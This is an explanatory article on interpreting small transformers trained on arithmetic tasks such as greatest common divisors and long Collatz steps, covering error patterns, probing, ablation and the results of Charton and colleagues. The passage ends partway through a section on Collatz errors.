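# Using the known mathematics of a task to interpret what a neural network has learned

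## How the mathematics of a task helps to interpret a network

A neural network computes its answers using numbers called weights, which training adjusts automatically until the network does well on examples. Because nobody writes the procedure it follows, a network can give right answers without the people who trained it knowing how it reaches them. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out.

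Networks trained on mathematical tasks are easier to interpret in one respect, because researchers can compare them with what is already known about the task. The greatest common divisor of two integers (the largest number that divides both), for example, has an exact definition, several known algorithms and more than two thousand years of theorems behind it. Researchers have little to compare a network with when it writes prose or recognises faces, because no one can state exactly which computation those tasks require. Here, *task structure* means whatever mathematics already establishes about a task, including its algorithms, its symmetries and the kinds of input that behave alike.

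Researchers have used the mathematical structure of tasks to explain a range of trained networks, some from their answers alone and some from their weights. In most of this work, they want to know how much of a network's method they can infer from its mistakes. A network that gets one answer in five wrong may err at random, or its errors may follow a pattern that reveals its method.

### What a transformer does with a number

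Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, though usually tiny ones. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In arithmetic, a token is typically one digit or a sign. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of overwriting it, so researchers can ask what each part contributed, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The vectors computed along the way are the network's activations. At the end, the network gives every token in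 the vocabulary a score, called its *logit*. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the most likely token usually becomes the next piece of the answer.

Integers are given to the network as digits in a chosen *encoding base*. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two integers and tried bases from 2 to 10,000. The number 160 takes three tokens in base 10 (1, 6 and 0), two in base 30 (5 and 10, because 160 = 5 × 30 + 10) and eight in base 2. A larger base shortens the sequences but requires a larger vocabulary.

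The base determines which facts about a number are easy to see. In base 10, the last digit shows whether the number is divisible by 2, 5 or 10. In any base, the last digit is the number's *residue* modulo the base, which is the remainder when the number is divided by the base. In an odd base, whether a number is even depends on all its digits. A researcher who knows this can guess before training which inputs will be hard for a network in each base. Numbers with the same residue are an example of an *input class*, a set of inputs that the theory treats alike.

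The usual measure of success is accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the network's answer is exactly right. Ideally, none of these inputs were used in training. Accuracy depends heavily on what the test set contains. Two integers drawn at random have greatest common divisor 1 with probability 6/π², or about 61 per cent, so a network that always answered 1 would score about 61 per cent on random pairs. Charton also tested on pairs whose greatest common divisors were spread evenly from 1 to 100, where the same network would score 1 per cent.

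### Function, algorithm and implementation

A trained network can be described in three ways that are easily confused. The *function* determines the answer for each input, the *algorithm* is the series of steps that leads from the input to the answer, and the *implementation* is the way particular weights carry out those steps. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed this division in 1982 for information-processing systems in general. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

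Many algorithms can usually compute the same function. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) studies the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. One can either sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, 10 or count and look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva devised six procedures, four that sort and two that count, hard-coded a transformer for each, and generated 100 variants of each transformer with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so correct answers alone could not show whether a network sorted or counted. But the activations differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, a measure of their similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

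Sun and Toneva made their networks differ on purpose, but training can also produce such differences without any deliberate intervention. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks trained to add modulo a fixed number learn different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement about such networks to mixing Marr's levels of analysis.

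Wrong answers are more informative. Suppose that a network for the list task takes a shortcut and accepts any list that adds up to 55, as 1 + 2 + … + 10 does. It would wrongly accept 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10. Its accuracy on random lists would still be high, because only about 4 in 100 add up to 55. But a researcher who has thought of the shortcut can test for it with a few hundred lists of this kind. If the network rejects them all, the researcher can rule out the shortcut, while accepting them all would show that the network is neither sorting nor counting properly.

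Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had to say how many letters a list contained. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29. Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30, so GPT-4 cannot simply have been counting. Ku and colleagues suggest that it probably did better on 30 because that number is more common in ordinary text.

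A correct algorithm makes no errors when every step is carried out properly, so a wrong answer tests an algorithm together with some fault, such as a shortcut or a step that goes wrong.

### From theory to a tested rule

Researchers used this reasoning to study children before they used it to study transformers. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a pupil who added 328 and 917 and got 1345, which is 100 too many. He never cleared the carry, so a 1 carried out of the first column was still added in the third. This one fault explains every answer on his page, including the correct ones. Brown and colleagues used it to predict that he would answer 1361 and 700 on two new sums.

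Another pupil had a reputation for random errors for much of a school year. When a column produced a carry, he wrote down the carry and threw away the units digit, so 2975 + 1828 came out as 3191. That sum was part of a word problem, and his teacher saw only the final answer, so the teacher concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

For a network the procedure goes roughly like this:

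1. Derive from the theory the input classes, the candidate algorithms and the *invariants*, which are properties that every correct answer must have. (The product of two odd numbers is odd, for instance.)
2. Work out what each candidate gets right and, for each plausible fault, what it answers when it goes wrong.
3. Sort the network's answers by input class and look for an *error pattern*, a regularity in which inputs it gets wrong and in what it answers instead.
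4. State a rule that gives the network's answer to any input, wrong answers included.
5. Test the rule on inputs that had no part in forming it, or inside the network.

Predicting which wrong answer a network will give is far harder than predicting that it will be wrong, so a rule that does this deserves more trust. Testing the rule on new inputs matters because anyone who tries enough rules will find one that fits a given batch of errors by luck. The search may also find no rule. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) noted that computer programs for diagnosing children's subtraction errors had failed with about half of the children.

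### Answers alone, or the inside as well

So far the researcher has needed little besides the network's answers. *Input-output analysis*, which Barez and colleagues call behavioural, treats the network as a black box. The researcher chooses inputs, then records and compares the answers. This takes little effort and works even when the network's owner keeps the weights private. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, argue that it suits mathematics especially well because known theorems help to make sense of the answers. Its weakness, as the 600 list-checking networks illustrate, is that two networks can agree on every input tried and still compute differently, so they may give different answers on a new input.

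*Internal analysis* explains a network from its weights and activations. Task structure helps here too, since a formula for the answer is also a list of intermediate quantities to look for. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to report one digit of a number in a chosen base. The input consists of a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the answer is

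⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B.

The answer is the remainder when the integer part of N/B^D is divided by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the integer part is 15, and the remainder is also 15. Three networks averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of N and B that had not occurred in training.

The formula has obvious stages, first B^D and then the quotient. Darade and Thorat looked for both at the position of the digit D using linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations that a researcher fits to predict some quantity. The *variance explained*, the share of the quantity's variation that the fitted sum reproduces, was 100 per cent for B^D and 96 per cent for the quotient. These results do not establish that the network follows the formula stage by stage, partly because probes could also recover a good deal of both quantities from untrained networks.

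Darade and Thorat therefore used *ablation*, which means removing or replacing part of a network's computation to see how its answers change. When they blocked the answer positions from attending to the digit D in every layer, accuracy fell to 32 per cent, so the network does depend on that route. They then replaced what the answer positions read from D's position with its counterpart from another prompt. If the route carried the quotient, using a prompt with a different N should have changed the answer. It never did, and neither did using a prompt with a different B. Using a prompt with a different D changed the answer to the other prompt's answer in 99.84 per cent of cases. The quotient was present in the activations, but the network used only D along this route. It may still compute the quotient elsewhere, as Darade and Thorat did not analyse the workings of the final stage, where the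 network combines N, B and D.

Looking inside a network does not guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively. Two different algorithms each passed a standard intervention test with a perfect score at several places in the network. This is one reason formal criteria for an interpretation are hard to settle.

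### An invented example: 37 × 48

In a hypothetical example, a transformer that multiplies two-digit numbers in base 10 receives 37 × 48 and outputs 1767. The correct answer is 1776.

Casting out nines, an old check on multiplication, uses the fact that a number has the same residue modulo 9 as the sum of its digits. This is true because 10, 100, 1000 and so on all leave remainder 1 when divided by 9. The digits of 1776 and 1767 both add up to 21, which has residue 3, so the wrong answer still has the residue that a correct answer must have.

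That already rules out a single forgotten carry as the explanation for 1767. In schoolbook multiplication of two-digit numbers, every carry lies between 1 and 8. Forgetting one lowers the answer by the carry times a power of ten, which shifts the residue modulo 9 by the size of the carry, so the residue always changes. For example, forgetting the 5 carried from 7 × 8 gives 1726, which has residue 7.

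One error with the right residue modulo 9 means little, because about one wrong answer in nine would have it by chance. Suppose that a researcher collects 200 errors and finds that 190 have the right residue, when chance would produce only about 22. The network may be computing products modulo 9 and getting the rest only roughly right, but it may also be computing every digit correctly and then writing two of them in the wrong order. Swapping two digits doesn't change their sum, so the residue modulo 9 stays the same.

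| Supposed fault | Possible wrong answers | Residue modulo 9 | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forgotten carry | 1726, 1676 | wrong | changed |
| Two digits swapped | 1767, 7176 | right | same as in 1776 |
| Right residue, otherwise only roughly right | 1758, 1767, 1785 | right | usually changed |

The answer 1767 fits both of the lower rows, but 1785 would fit only the last. Of the 1,000 four-digit numbers with residue 3 modulo 9, only 12 consist of the digits 1, 7, 7 and 6. The researcher can therefore count how many of the 190 errors are rearrangements of the correct digits. If nearly all of them are, swapping explains the data without modulo-9 arithmetic. New inputs can also help distinguish the two explanations. Swapping digits in 666 changes nothing, so a network whose only fault is swapping should get 37 × 18 = 666 right, while a network that computes only the residue and the rough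 size might well answer 675.

Retraining the network in another base is a poor test because both explanations predict the same result. In base 12, a swap preserves the residue modulo 11. Summing a number's digits also gives its residue modulo 11, so a network that had found residues this way would be expected to change from 9 to 11 as well.

A more direct test is to look for activations that encode the residue modulo 9 and ablate them. If the network relies on these activations, its wrong answers should then spread over all nine residues, but if it is only swapping digits, the same swaps should still appear.

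## Greatest common divisors: predictions explained by three rules

Charton's study of the greatest common divisor (GCD) applies this procedure to real networks, using only their answers. Existing algorithms compute GCDs quickly and reliably, so nobody needs a network for the task. The first version, *Can transformers learn the greatest common divisor?* (2023), justifies the study by pointing out that scientists increasingly consider using transformers in research, where weak arithmetic would limit the transformers' usefulness. Charton presented a revised version in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

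Charton's networks did poorly on related tasks. Those trained to reduce fractions to lowest terms, which requires the GCD, got at most about one in 500 right. For the GCD, he trained four-layer transformers on pairs of integers drawn uniformly from 1 to one million. There are 10¹² such pairs, so almost every test pair was new to the network. After every 300,000 training examples, which he calls an epoch, he tested the network on 100,000 random pairs and on another 100,000 pairs spread evenly across 100 GCD values. He used the second set to count how many of those values the network got right.

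In base 10, the best of six networks was right on 84.7 per cent of random pairs but got only 13 of the 100 GCDs right. In base 420, the best was right on 96.8 per cent of pairs and got 38 GCDs right. In base 31, the figures were 61.3 per cent and 2, barely better than always answering 1.

The size of the network hardly mattered. In base 30, a one-layer network with fewer than 300,000 weights reached 93.3 per cent, and a 24-layer network with 714 million weights reached 93.4 per cent. Changing the base had a much larger effect, so the explanation probably had to do with digits.

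### The rules

Charton sorted the answers by the true GCD of each pair and found that three rules describe them:

1. The network gives the same answer to almost all pairs (99.9 per cent) that have the same GCD.
2. The GCDs it gets right are products of primes that divide the base.
3. For a pair with GCD k, it answers with the largest of these correct GCDs that divides k.

In base 10, the GCDs up to 100 that the network predicts correctly are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. The numbers 84 and 120 have GCD 12, and the largest divisor of 12 on this list is 4, so the network outputs 4. It does the same for almost every other pair with GCD 12. It outputs 5 when the GCD is 15, and 1 when the GCD is 7.

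The rules also predict the model's wrong answers. In base 10, the list of 13 GCDs that the model gets right determines its answers for the other 87, with no parameters to adjust. Charton published the model's most common answer for every GCD from 1 to 100 in six bases. The rules predict these answers, each of which the model gave for at least 98.7 per cent of the pairs with that GCD.

### Why the final digits matter

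In base 10, the last two digits of a number determine whether it is divisible by 4 or by 25, because the earlier digits only add multiples of 100, which is divisible by both. In general, if d divides Bⁿ, the last n digits of a number in base B determine whether it is divisible by d. A network could therefore recognise multiples of 4 in base 10 from 25 endings (00, 04, 08, ..., 96) without doing any division.

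Base 2 is simpler still, since a number is divisible by 2ⁿ exactly when its binary form ends in at least n zeros. In binary, 8 and 12 are 1000 and 1100. The smaller count of final zeros is two, and 2² = 4 is the correct GCD. For 7 and 14, which are 111 and 1110, the smaller count is zero, so the same method gives 2⁰ = 1. The network also answers 1, but the correct GCD is 7.

Because 31 is prime, the final digits of a number in base 31 don't show whether it is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. That explains why the network predicted only two GCDs correctly, 1 and 31.

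Charton adds that networks learn only the divisors that can be tested from a number's last two digits. This fits the results for larger composite bases. In base 420, the network learned 16, which divides 420², but not 32, which doesn't. In small bases, however, networks also learned divisors that take more than two digits to test, such as 16 in base 10, which takes four, and 64 in base 2, which takes six.

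### From the list to the accuracy

The rules can also be checked against a number that Charton measured separately, the accuracy on random pairs. Two random integers have GCD k with probability 6/(π²k²), a result from 1883. A network that follows the rules is right exactly when the GCD is on its list, so its expected accuracy is the sum of these probabilities over the list. For base 2 this is

(6/π²) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = (6/π²) × 4/3 ≈ 81.1 per cent.

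For a base with several prime factors, the sums for the separate primes multiply. In base 10, the sum is 1.332 for the powers of 2 up to 16 and 1.0416 for the powers of 5 up to 25. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.6079 × 1.332 × 1.0416, or 84.3 per cent.

| Base | Learned list: all products of | Expected accuracy (%) | Measured accuracy (%) | Correct GCDs up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | {1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64} | 81.1 | 81.6 | 7 |
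| 10 | {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} and {1, 5, 25} | 84.3 | 84.7 | 13 |
| 15 | {1, 3, 9, 27} and {1, 5, 25} | 71.2 | 71.7 | 9 |
| 30 | {1, 2, 4, 8}, {1, 3, 9, 27} and {1, 5, 25} | 94.6 | 94.7 | 27 |
| 31 | {1, 31} | 60.9 | 61.3 | 2 |
| 420 | {1, 2, 4, 8, 16}, {1, 3, 9}, {1, 5, 25} and {1, 7} | 96.7 | 96.8 | 38 |
| 997 | {1} | 60.8 | 61.3 | 1 |

The measured accuracies are all slightly higher than predicted. In base 997, the network gets only GCD 1 right, so it should score 60.8 per cent, but Charton reports 61.3. The excess shrinks as accuracy rises, as it would if it came from luck in sampling the test pairs, and Charton reports the best of six runs. The half-point gap in base 2 is therefore probably not a failure of the rules.

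In an appendix, Charton combines the primes by a different formula, which gives 88.6 per cent for base 10 and 80.3 per cent for base 15. He attributes results below the theoretical figures to prime powers that the network has not learned. But in base 10 the missing powers account for only about a tenth of a percentage point. The formula is wrong, and the discrepancy disappears when we add up the probabilities directly.

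Small GCDs are so common among random pairs of integers that a network can reach 84 per cent accuracy by predicting only 13 GCDs correctly. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, therefore judged their own GCD networks by the number of GCDs they predicted correctly.

### Why the answers do not look like Euclid's algorithm

Euclid's algorithm is the obvious guess for how any machine finds GCDs. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. For 120 and 84, the remainders are 36, 12 and 0, so the GCD is 12, the last remainder before zero.

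If a network ran Euclid's algorithm with some fault, such as stopping too early, it should fail on pairs that need many divisions. The numbers 832,040 and 514,229 need 28, close to the worst case for numbers under a million. Their GCD is 1, so the rules predict that the network will get it right. The numbers 7 and 14 need only one division, and the base-10 network gets their GCD wrong. Euclid's algorithm also doesn't depend on how the numbers are written, whereas these mistakes change completely with the base. Difficulty with long division in some bases wouldn't explain why a network answers 4 for nearly every pair with GCD 12.

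Charton describes the process as a sieve instead. The network groups pairs of numbers by the common divisors it can detect. When it learns a new prime, it splits each existing group by whether that prime divides both numbers.

### How the list grows

The sieve also fits the course of training, because the network learns GCDs in batches. In base 30, a network began with the products of {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 9} and {1, 5}, which make 17 GCDs up to 100. Around epoch 50 it learned 25, along with 50, 75 and 100. Around epoch 220 it added 8, 24, 40 and 72, and at epoch 660 it added 27 and 54, bringing the total to 27 GCDs. The three rules held throughout as the list of learned GCDs grew.

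The network learned one class of input at a time. Charton and Narayanan later stressed how odd this is, since one would expect a network to improve gradually on all its inputs. Their own networks for the Collatz sequence learned in the same way.

The early part of this process is fast. In *Int2Int* (Charton, 2025), a manual for the software, a base-1000 network trains for one epoch in about six minutes on one graphics processor. It then gets 8,323 of 10,000 random pairs right. All of these have GCD 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 20 or 40, and the network misses only seven pairs with those GCDs. It gets the other 1,670 pairs wrong, and several hundred of those should have GCD 3.

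With much longer training, networks that use large bases do learn to predict a GCD of 3. In one base-1000 run, the network predicted 13 GCDs correctly after 84 epochs, and then its training error stayed flat for about a hundred epochs. At epoch 188 it got 0.2 per cent of the pairs with GCD 3 right. Five epochs later it got 93 per cent right, after seeing only about 100,000 more such pairs. It then learned multiples of 3, and by epoch 220 it predicted 22 GCDs correctly.

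Charton therefore widened the second rule to include products of small primes as well as of the base's prime factors, and left the other two rules unchanged. The wider list still predicts the accuracy. In base 2023, which is 7 × 17², one network learned 3 at epoch 101, 2 at epoch 205 and 4 at epoch 599. Summing over its list gives a predicted accuracy of 62.2 per cent before these additions and 90.8 per cent after them. Charton reports that accuracy rose from 63 to 91 per cent.

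He compares these jumps to grokking, the delayed generalisation that researchers first saw in modular arithmetic. The resemblance is partial, because grokking normally happens long after a network has fitted a fixed training set, and these networks kept receiving new examples. Like the transformers, two older designs that read a sequence one token at a time, LSTM and GRU, did best in bases such as 210 and 420 and learned small primes late in large bases.

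### What changes with the training data

When training numbers are drawn uniformly from 1 to a million, nine in ten are above 100,000, and pairs like 6 and 9 almost never appear. Charton next drew the numbers from a *log-uniform* distribution, in which one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit numbers. Both numbers were below 100 in 11 per cent of these training pairs. He still tested on uniform pairs, so the training data was now less like the test data.

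The results still improved in every base. The base-10 network went from 13 correct GCDs to 48, and the best network, which used base 2401, reached 73. In base 10, the network learned the GCDs roughly in order of size. It learned 1, 2, 4 and 5 within three epochs, 3 and 8 by the 25th, 7 and 9 by about the 220th, and 11 by about the 750th.

The rules still held after this change, including their predictions of wrong answers. In the best bases, the GCDs that the network still got wrong were mostly the 16 primes from 29 to 97, for which it answered 1, and small multiples of those primes. For example, it answered 3 for 87, which is 3 × 29. The exception was when a network was learning a new divisor. For a few epochs, it could answer 7 for some pairs with GCD 49 and 49 for others, instead of giving a single answer for each GCD.

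Charton then made the GCDs in the training data log-uniform too, so that GCD k occurred with probability proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². This made large GCDs less rare, and every network in a base above 1000 correctly predicted between 87 and 91 GCDs. The best of them predicted all composite GCDs up to 100 and all prime GCDs up to 53.

This lowered accuracy on random pairs, where small GCDs are the most common. In base 1000 the number of correct GCDs rose from 71 to 91, but accuracy on random pairs fell from 99.1 to 97.9 per cent. In base 2 the network failed to learn GCD 1 and scored 16.5 per cent.

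Repeating training examples also lengthens the list of GCDs that a network learns. Charton and Kempe trained base-1000 networks on about a billion examples, counting repeats. The networks learned 27 GCDs on average when nearly every example was new, and 62 when they saw 25 million examples about 42 times each. In another experiment, a random set of 50,000 examples supplied a quarter of the training data, with each appearing about 3,000 times, and the average rose to 69. Choosing these examples for their size or their GCD helped little, if at all. The list therefore depends on the training schedule as well as the base, and a transformer may be able to learn a GCD that is missing from it.

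### What breaks when every GCD is equally common

If rarer GCDs need more examples, one possible remedy is to make all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common in training. When Charton tried this with numbers drawn uniformly, the rules partly failed.

In base 10, accuracy on random pairs was 81 per cent at epoch 266, 6 per cent one epoch later and 4 per cent after that. The number of correct GCDs stayed at about 14, but which ones were correct kept changing.

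| True GCD | Epoch 266 | Epoch 267 | Epoch 268 | Epoch 269 | Epoch 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 1 | 19 (or 11) | 73 | 7 | 13 |
| 2, 6, 14 or 18 | 2 | 66 | 26 | 62 | 66 |
| 4 or 12 | 44 | 4 | 4 | 44 | 4 |
| 5 or 15 | 5 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 5 |

The network still groups GCDs as before, treating 1, 3, 7 and 9 alike because none is divisible by 2 or 5. It also still answers with a member of the group, since 73 is not divisible by 2 or 5 either. But it no longer consistently answers with the smallest member, so the third rule fails. Accuracy jumps by about 61 percentage points whenever the answer for the first group is 1.

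The frequencies of GCDs in the training data explain this. Among random pairs whose GCD is not divisible by 2 or 5, about 84 per cent have GCD 1, so a network that can't tell these GCDs apart does best by always answering 1. When all GCDs from 1 to 100 are equally common, the 40 that are not divisible by 2 or 5 are equally likely, so always answering 73 is right as often as always answering 1.

The results with balanced training data suggest that the network sorts pairs into groups and gives each group one answer, rather than finding the divisors that both numbers share and reporting the largest. The original rule, "the largest number on the list that divides k", fits both descriptions. That number is also the smallest member of its group, and in ordinary training data the smallest member is the most common, so a network that gave each group its most frequent answer would produce exactly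 the same answers, right and wrong. The error pattern in the first experiments came partly from the digits and partly from how often each GCD occurred in training.

The rules broke down further in base 1000. Up to about epoch 200 the network behaved like the one in base 10, sorting pairs into 14 groups and giving each group a single answer that changed during training. It then learned to detect 11, 3 and 7, in that order, and began to give different answers to pairs in the same group. By epoch 400 it gave 18 different answers to pairs with GCD 1, none of them more than 13 per cent of the time. Even the first rule had now failed, and Charton calls the predictions at this stage uninterpretable.

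Yet the network kept learning, starting with the largest GCDs, whose groups had the fewest members. By epoch 740 it predicted 95 of the 100 GCDs correctly, and networks using other bases reached 99. It did worst on the smallest GCDs and answered only 43 per cent of pairs with GCD 1 correctly. On random pairs, errors on GCD 1 alone would make about 35 per cent of its answers wrong. So the networks with the most correct GCDs were also the hardest to explain from their answers, partly because they made fewer of the regular mistakes that had revealed how the earlier networks worked.

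### How does the network test divisibility?

Even where the rules hold, they describe only the network's answers, not how it computes them. A base-10 network might recognise multiples of 4 from a memorised set of endings or compute a remainder from the last two digits. It might test each number separately and then compare the results, or process both numbers together. All of these methods would give the same answers.

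The late-learned primes are harder to explain, because divisibility by them can't be read from a number's final digits. One possible explanation is that the networks use digit sums, as in casting out nines. In any base B, the sum of a number's digits can be used to test divisibility by the divisors of B − 1. Alternately adding and subtracting the digits, starting from the right, does the same for the divisors of B + 1. With log-uniform GCDs, the base-30 network learned 29 and 31 while still missing 7, which Charton found counter-intuitive. The base-211 network learned 2, 3, 5 and 7, the prime factors of 210, and also 4, which divides 212. These networks may be using digit sums. But the base-420 network learned 13, which divides neither 419 nor 421, so digit sums of this kind cannot explain all the late-learned primes.

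Finding the residues inside a network would not be enough to show that it had learned them. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) fitted linear probes to a base-8 network trained on a different arithmetic task. The probes recovered the residue modulo 16 perfectly, but they did equally well on an untrained network and on the raw digits. A probe that finds divisibility by 4 in a base-10 GCD network would be just as uninformative. Probing a base-1000 network for divisibility by 3, which depends on all the digits, could be more informative if the same probe did clearly worse on an untrained network.

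In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) did look inside a network after finding similar signs in its answers. Their transformer computed the remainder of aᵇ after division by a number c between 1 and 100. Drawing the training values of a and b from a log-uniform distribution raised its accuracy from 13 to 80 per cent. Partway through training, it answered 19 in all 10,012 test cases where the correct answer was 91, which looked like Charton's first rule. But those cases contained only 512 distinct inputs. When Africa and colleagues removed the duplicates and tested more inputs, the most common answer became 1, and the network still answered 19 only for inputs that came up often.

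Between epochs 1725 and 1750, accuracy rose from 20 to 100 per cent for c = 23, 46, 69 and 92 together, so the network seemed to have learned something about multiples of 23. Africa and colleagues plotted the number tokens' embeddings before and after the jump, marking the multiples of 23, but found no clear structure afterwards that would explain it.

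## Long Collatz steps: what right and wrong answers show

The greatest common divisor of two random numbers is usually small, so a network can do well by sorting pairs into groups and giving each group one answer. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan chose the long Collatz step, which has far too many possible answers for this approach. In his slides about the study, *Transformers for Mathematical Discovery*, Charton counts about 253 billion different answers for 500 billion possible inputs. A network has to calculate each answer, and the length of the calculation depends on the input.

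### The task

A Collatz sequence can start from any positive integer. Each even number n is followed by n/2, and each odd number n by 3n + 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every sequence eventually reaches 1, but the networks only had to compute a short stretch of a sequence. When n is odd, 3n + 1 is even, so the next step is always a halving, and the two steps can conveniently be merged into one that turns n into (3n + 1)/2.

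A *long Collatz step* starts from an odd number and runs two loops:

1. Replace n with (3n + 1)/2 and repeat until the result is even. The number of repetitions is k.
2. Halve the result and repeat until it is odd. The number of halvings is k′.

For n = 13, the first loop runs once and gives 20. Halving 20 twice gives 10 and then 5, so k = 1, k′ = 2 and the answer is 5.

Each pass through the first loop multiplies n + 1 by 3/2, because (3n + 1)/2 + 1 = (3/2)(n + 1). After k passes and k′ halvings, the answer is therefore

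κ(n) = ((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′.

For 13, this is (3/2 × 14 − 1)/4 = 20/4 = 5. If k and k′ were the same for every input, the network would only have to multiply by one constant and add another.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 small transformers, one for each encoding base from 2 to 57. Each network was trained on about 300 million random odd numbers below 10¹² and tested on 100,000 new ones. Accuracy ranged from 99.7 per cent in bases 24 and 32 to 25 per cent in base 3. The weakest even bases reached about 82 per cent, which only a few odd bases matched.

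### The same levels in every base

During training, accuracy rose in jumps and stayed level between them. Networks using very different bases levelled off at the same accuracies. The base-5 and base-53 networks, for instance, both finished at about 55.5 per cent.

Charton and Narayanan found the reason when they sorted the test inputs by their residues modulo powers of 2, or equivalently by their last binary digits. At each level, a network was right on more than 99 per cent of inputs with certain binary endings and on less than 1 per cent of all the others. Networks in every base learned the same endings in the same order, first 001, then 1011, then 1101 and 00111. This is surprising because only the base-2 network received its inputs in binary.

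Each of these endings belongs to one pair of loop lengths. Numbers ending in 001 are exactly those with k = 1 and k′ = 1, and numbers ending in 1101, such as 13, are exactly those with k = 1 and k′ = 2.

Half of all odd numbers have k = 1, a quarter have k = 2, an eighth have k = 3, and so on. The same holds for k′, whatever k is. The pair (k, k′) therefore occurs in a fraction 2^−(k+k′) of the inputs, which is 1/4 for (1, 1), 1/8 for (2, 1) and 1/16 for (3, 1). A network's expected accuracy is the sum of the fractions for the pairs it has learned.

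| Pairs (k, k′) learned at this step | Their binary endings | Expected accuracy so far (%) | Measured accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 001 | 25 | 24.8 (base 3) |
| (2, 1) | 1011 | 37.5 | 37.3 (base 11) |
| (1, 2), (3, 1) | 1101, 00111 | 56.25 | 55.4 (base 5) |
| (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 00101, 10011, 101111 | 71.875 | 71.4 (base 27) |
| (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (5, 1) | 110101, 000011, 110111, 0011111 | 82.8 | 82.6 (base 9) |

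After s of these steps, the expected accuracy is 1 − (2s + 1)/2^(s+1). (The paper misprints the fourth value as 71.825.)

The base affects how many steps a network completes, but not the levels. Chance also seems to affect the number of steps. Charton and Narayanan report 70.2 per cent for base 7 in one set of results and 36.9 per cent in another, both close to levels in the table.

### Why binary endings determine the loop lengths

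The value of k depends on how n ends in binary. If n ends in exactly k ones, then n + 1 ends in exactly k zeros, so n + 1 is 2^k times an odd number. Each pass through the first loop replaces one of those factors of 2 with a 3. After k passes no factor of 2 is left, so the current number plus 1 is odd. The current number is therefore even, which ends the loop.

The link between k′ and the ending is less obvious. If k = 1, then n has the form 4m + 1, the first loop gives 6m + 2, and one halving gives 3m + 1.

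- If m is even, 3m + 1 is odd and the second loop stops. So k′ = 1, and n ends in 001.
- If m is odd, write it as 2p + 1. Another halving gives 3p + 2. If p is odd, the loop stops there with k′ = 2, and n ends in 1101.
- If p is even, n ends in 0101. The next halving gives a number of the form 3q + 1, and the same cases arise again.

A quick way to find k′ is to compare the binary form of n, starting from the right, with the repeating sequence …010101. If s digits match before the first mismatch, then k′ = s − 1. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, which matches the sequence in three digits, so k′ = 2.

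Charton and Narayanan's Theorem 2 extends this to every k. For each k there is a fixed binary sequence that ends in k ones, and if n agrees with it in exactly the last s digits, then k′ = s − k. The digits to the left of the ones come from a list of numbers that starts with 3^k − 1. Each even number m is followed by m/2, and each odd number m by (m + 3^k)/2. From right to left, the digits are 0 for each even number in the list and 1 for each odd number. For k = 2 the numbers are 8, 4, 2, 1, 5, 7 and then 8 again, so the block 111000 repeats.

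For k = 3 the repeating block has 18 binary digits. In binary, 53,399 ends in three ones and its last 17 digits match the sequence for k = 3, so the theorem gives k′ = 14. The first loop takes 53,399 to 180,224, which is 2¹⁴ × 11, so the answer is 11.

Older theorems already imply much of this. Terras and Everett proved in the 1970s that each of the 2^j possible odd–even patterns for the first j numbers in a sequence corresponds to exactly one residue of n modulo 2^j (recounted in Kontorovich and Lagarias, 2009, *Stochastic Models for the 3x + 1 and 5x + 1 Problems*). A pair (k, k′) specifies one such pattern, made up of k odd numbers, k′ even numbers and a final odd number, so it has exactly one binary ending of k + k′ + 1 digits, which gives the frequencies. Charton mentions another earlier result in a second set of slides, *Mathematical Discovery*. Kontorovich and Sinai showed in *Structure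 Theorem for (d, g, h)-Maps* that the numbers of halvings after successive odd numbers behave like independent random variables. Theorem 2 adds a rule for finding each pair's ending.

A researcher who knew the older theorems could have listed the input classes before training any network. Charton and Narayanan instead arrived at the theorem by studying the networks' answers.

### Too few halvings

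To study the errors, Charton and Narayanan divided each wrong answer by the right one. The ratios clustered around a few values, whereas random errors would give scattered ratios.

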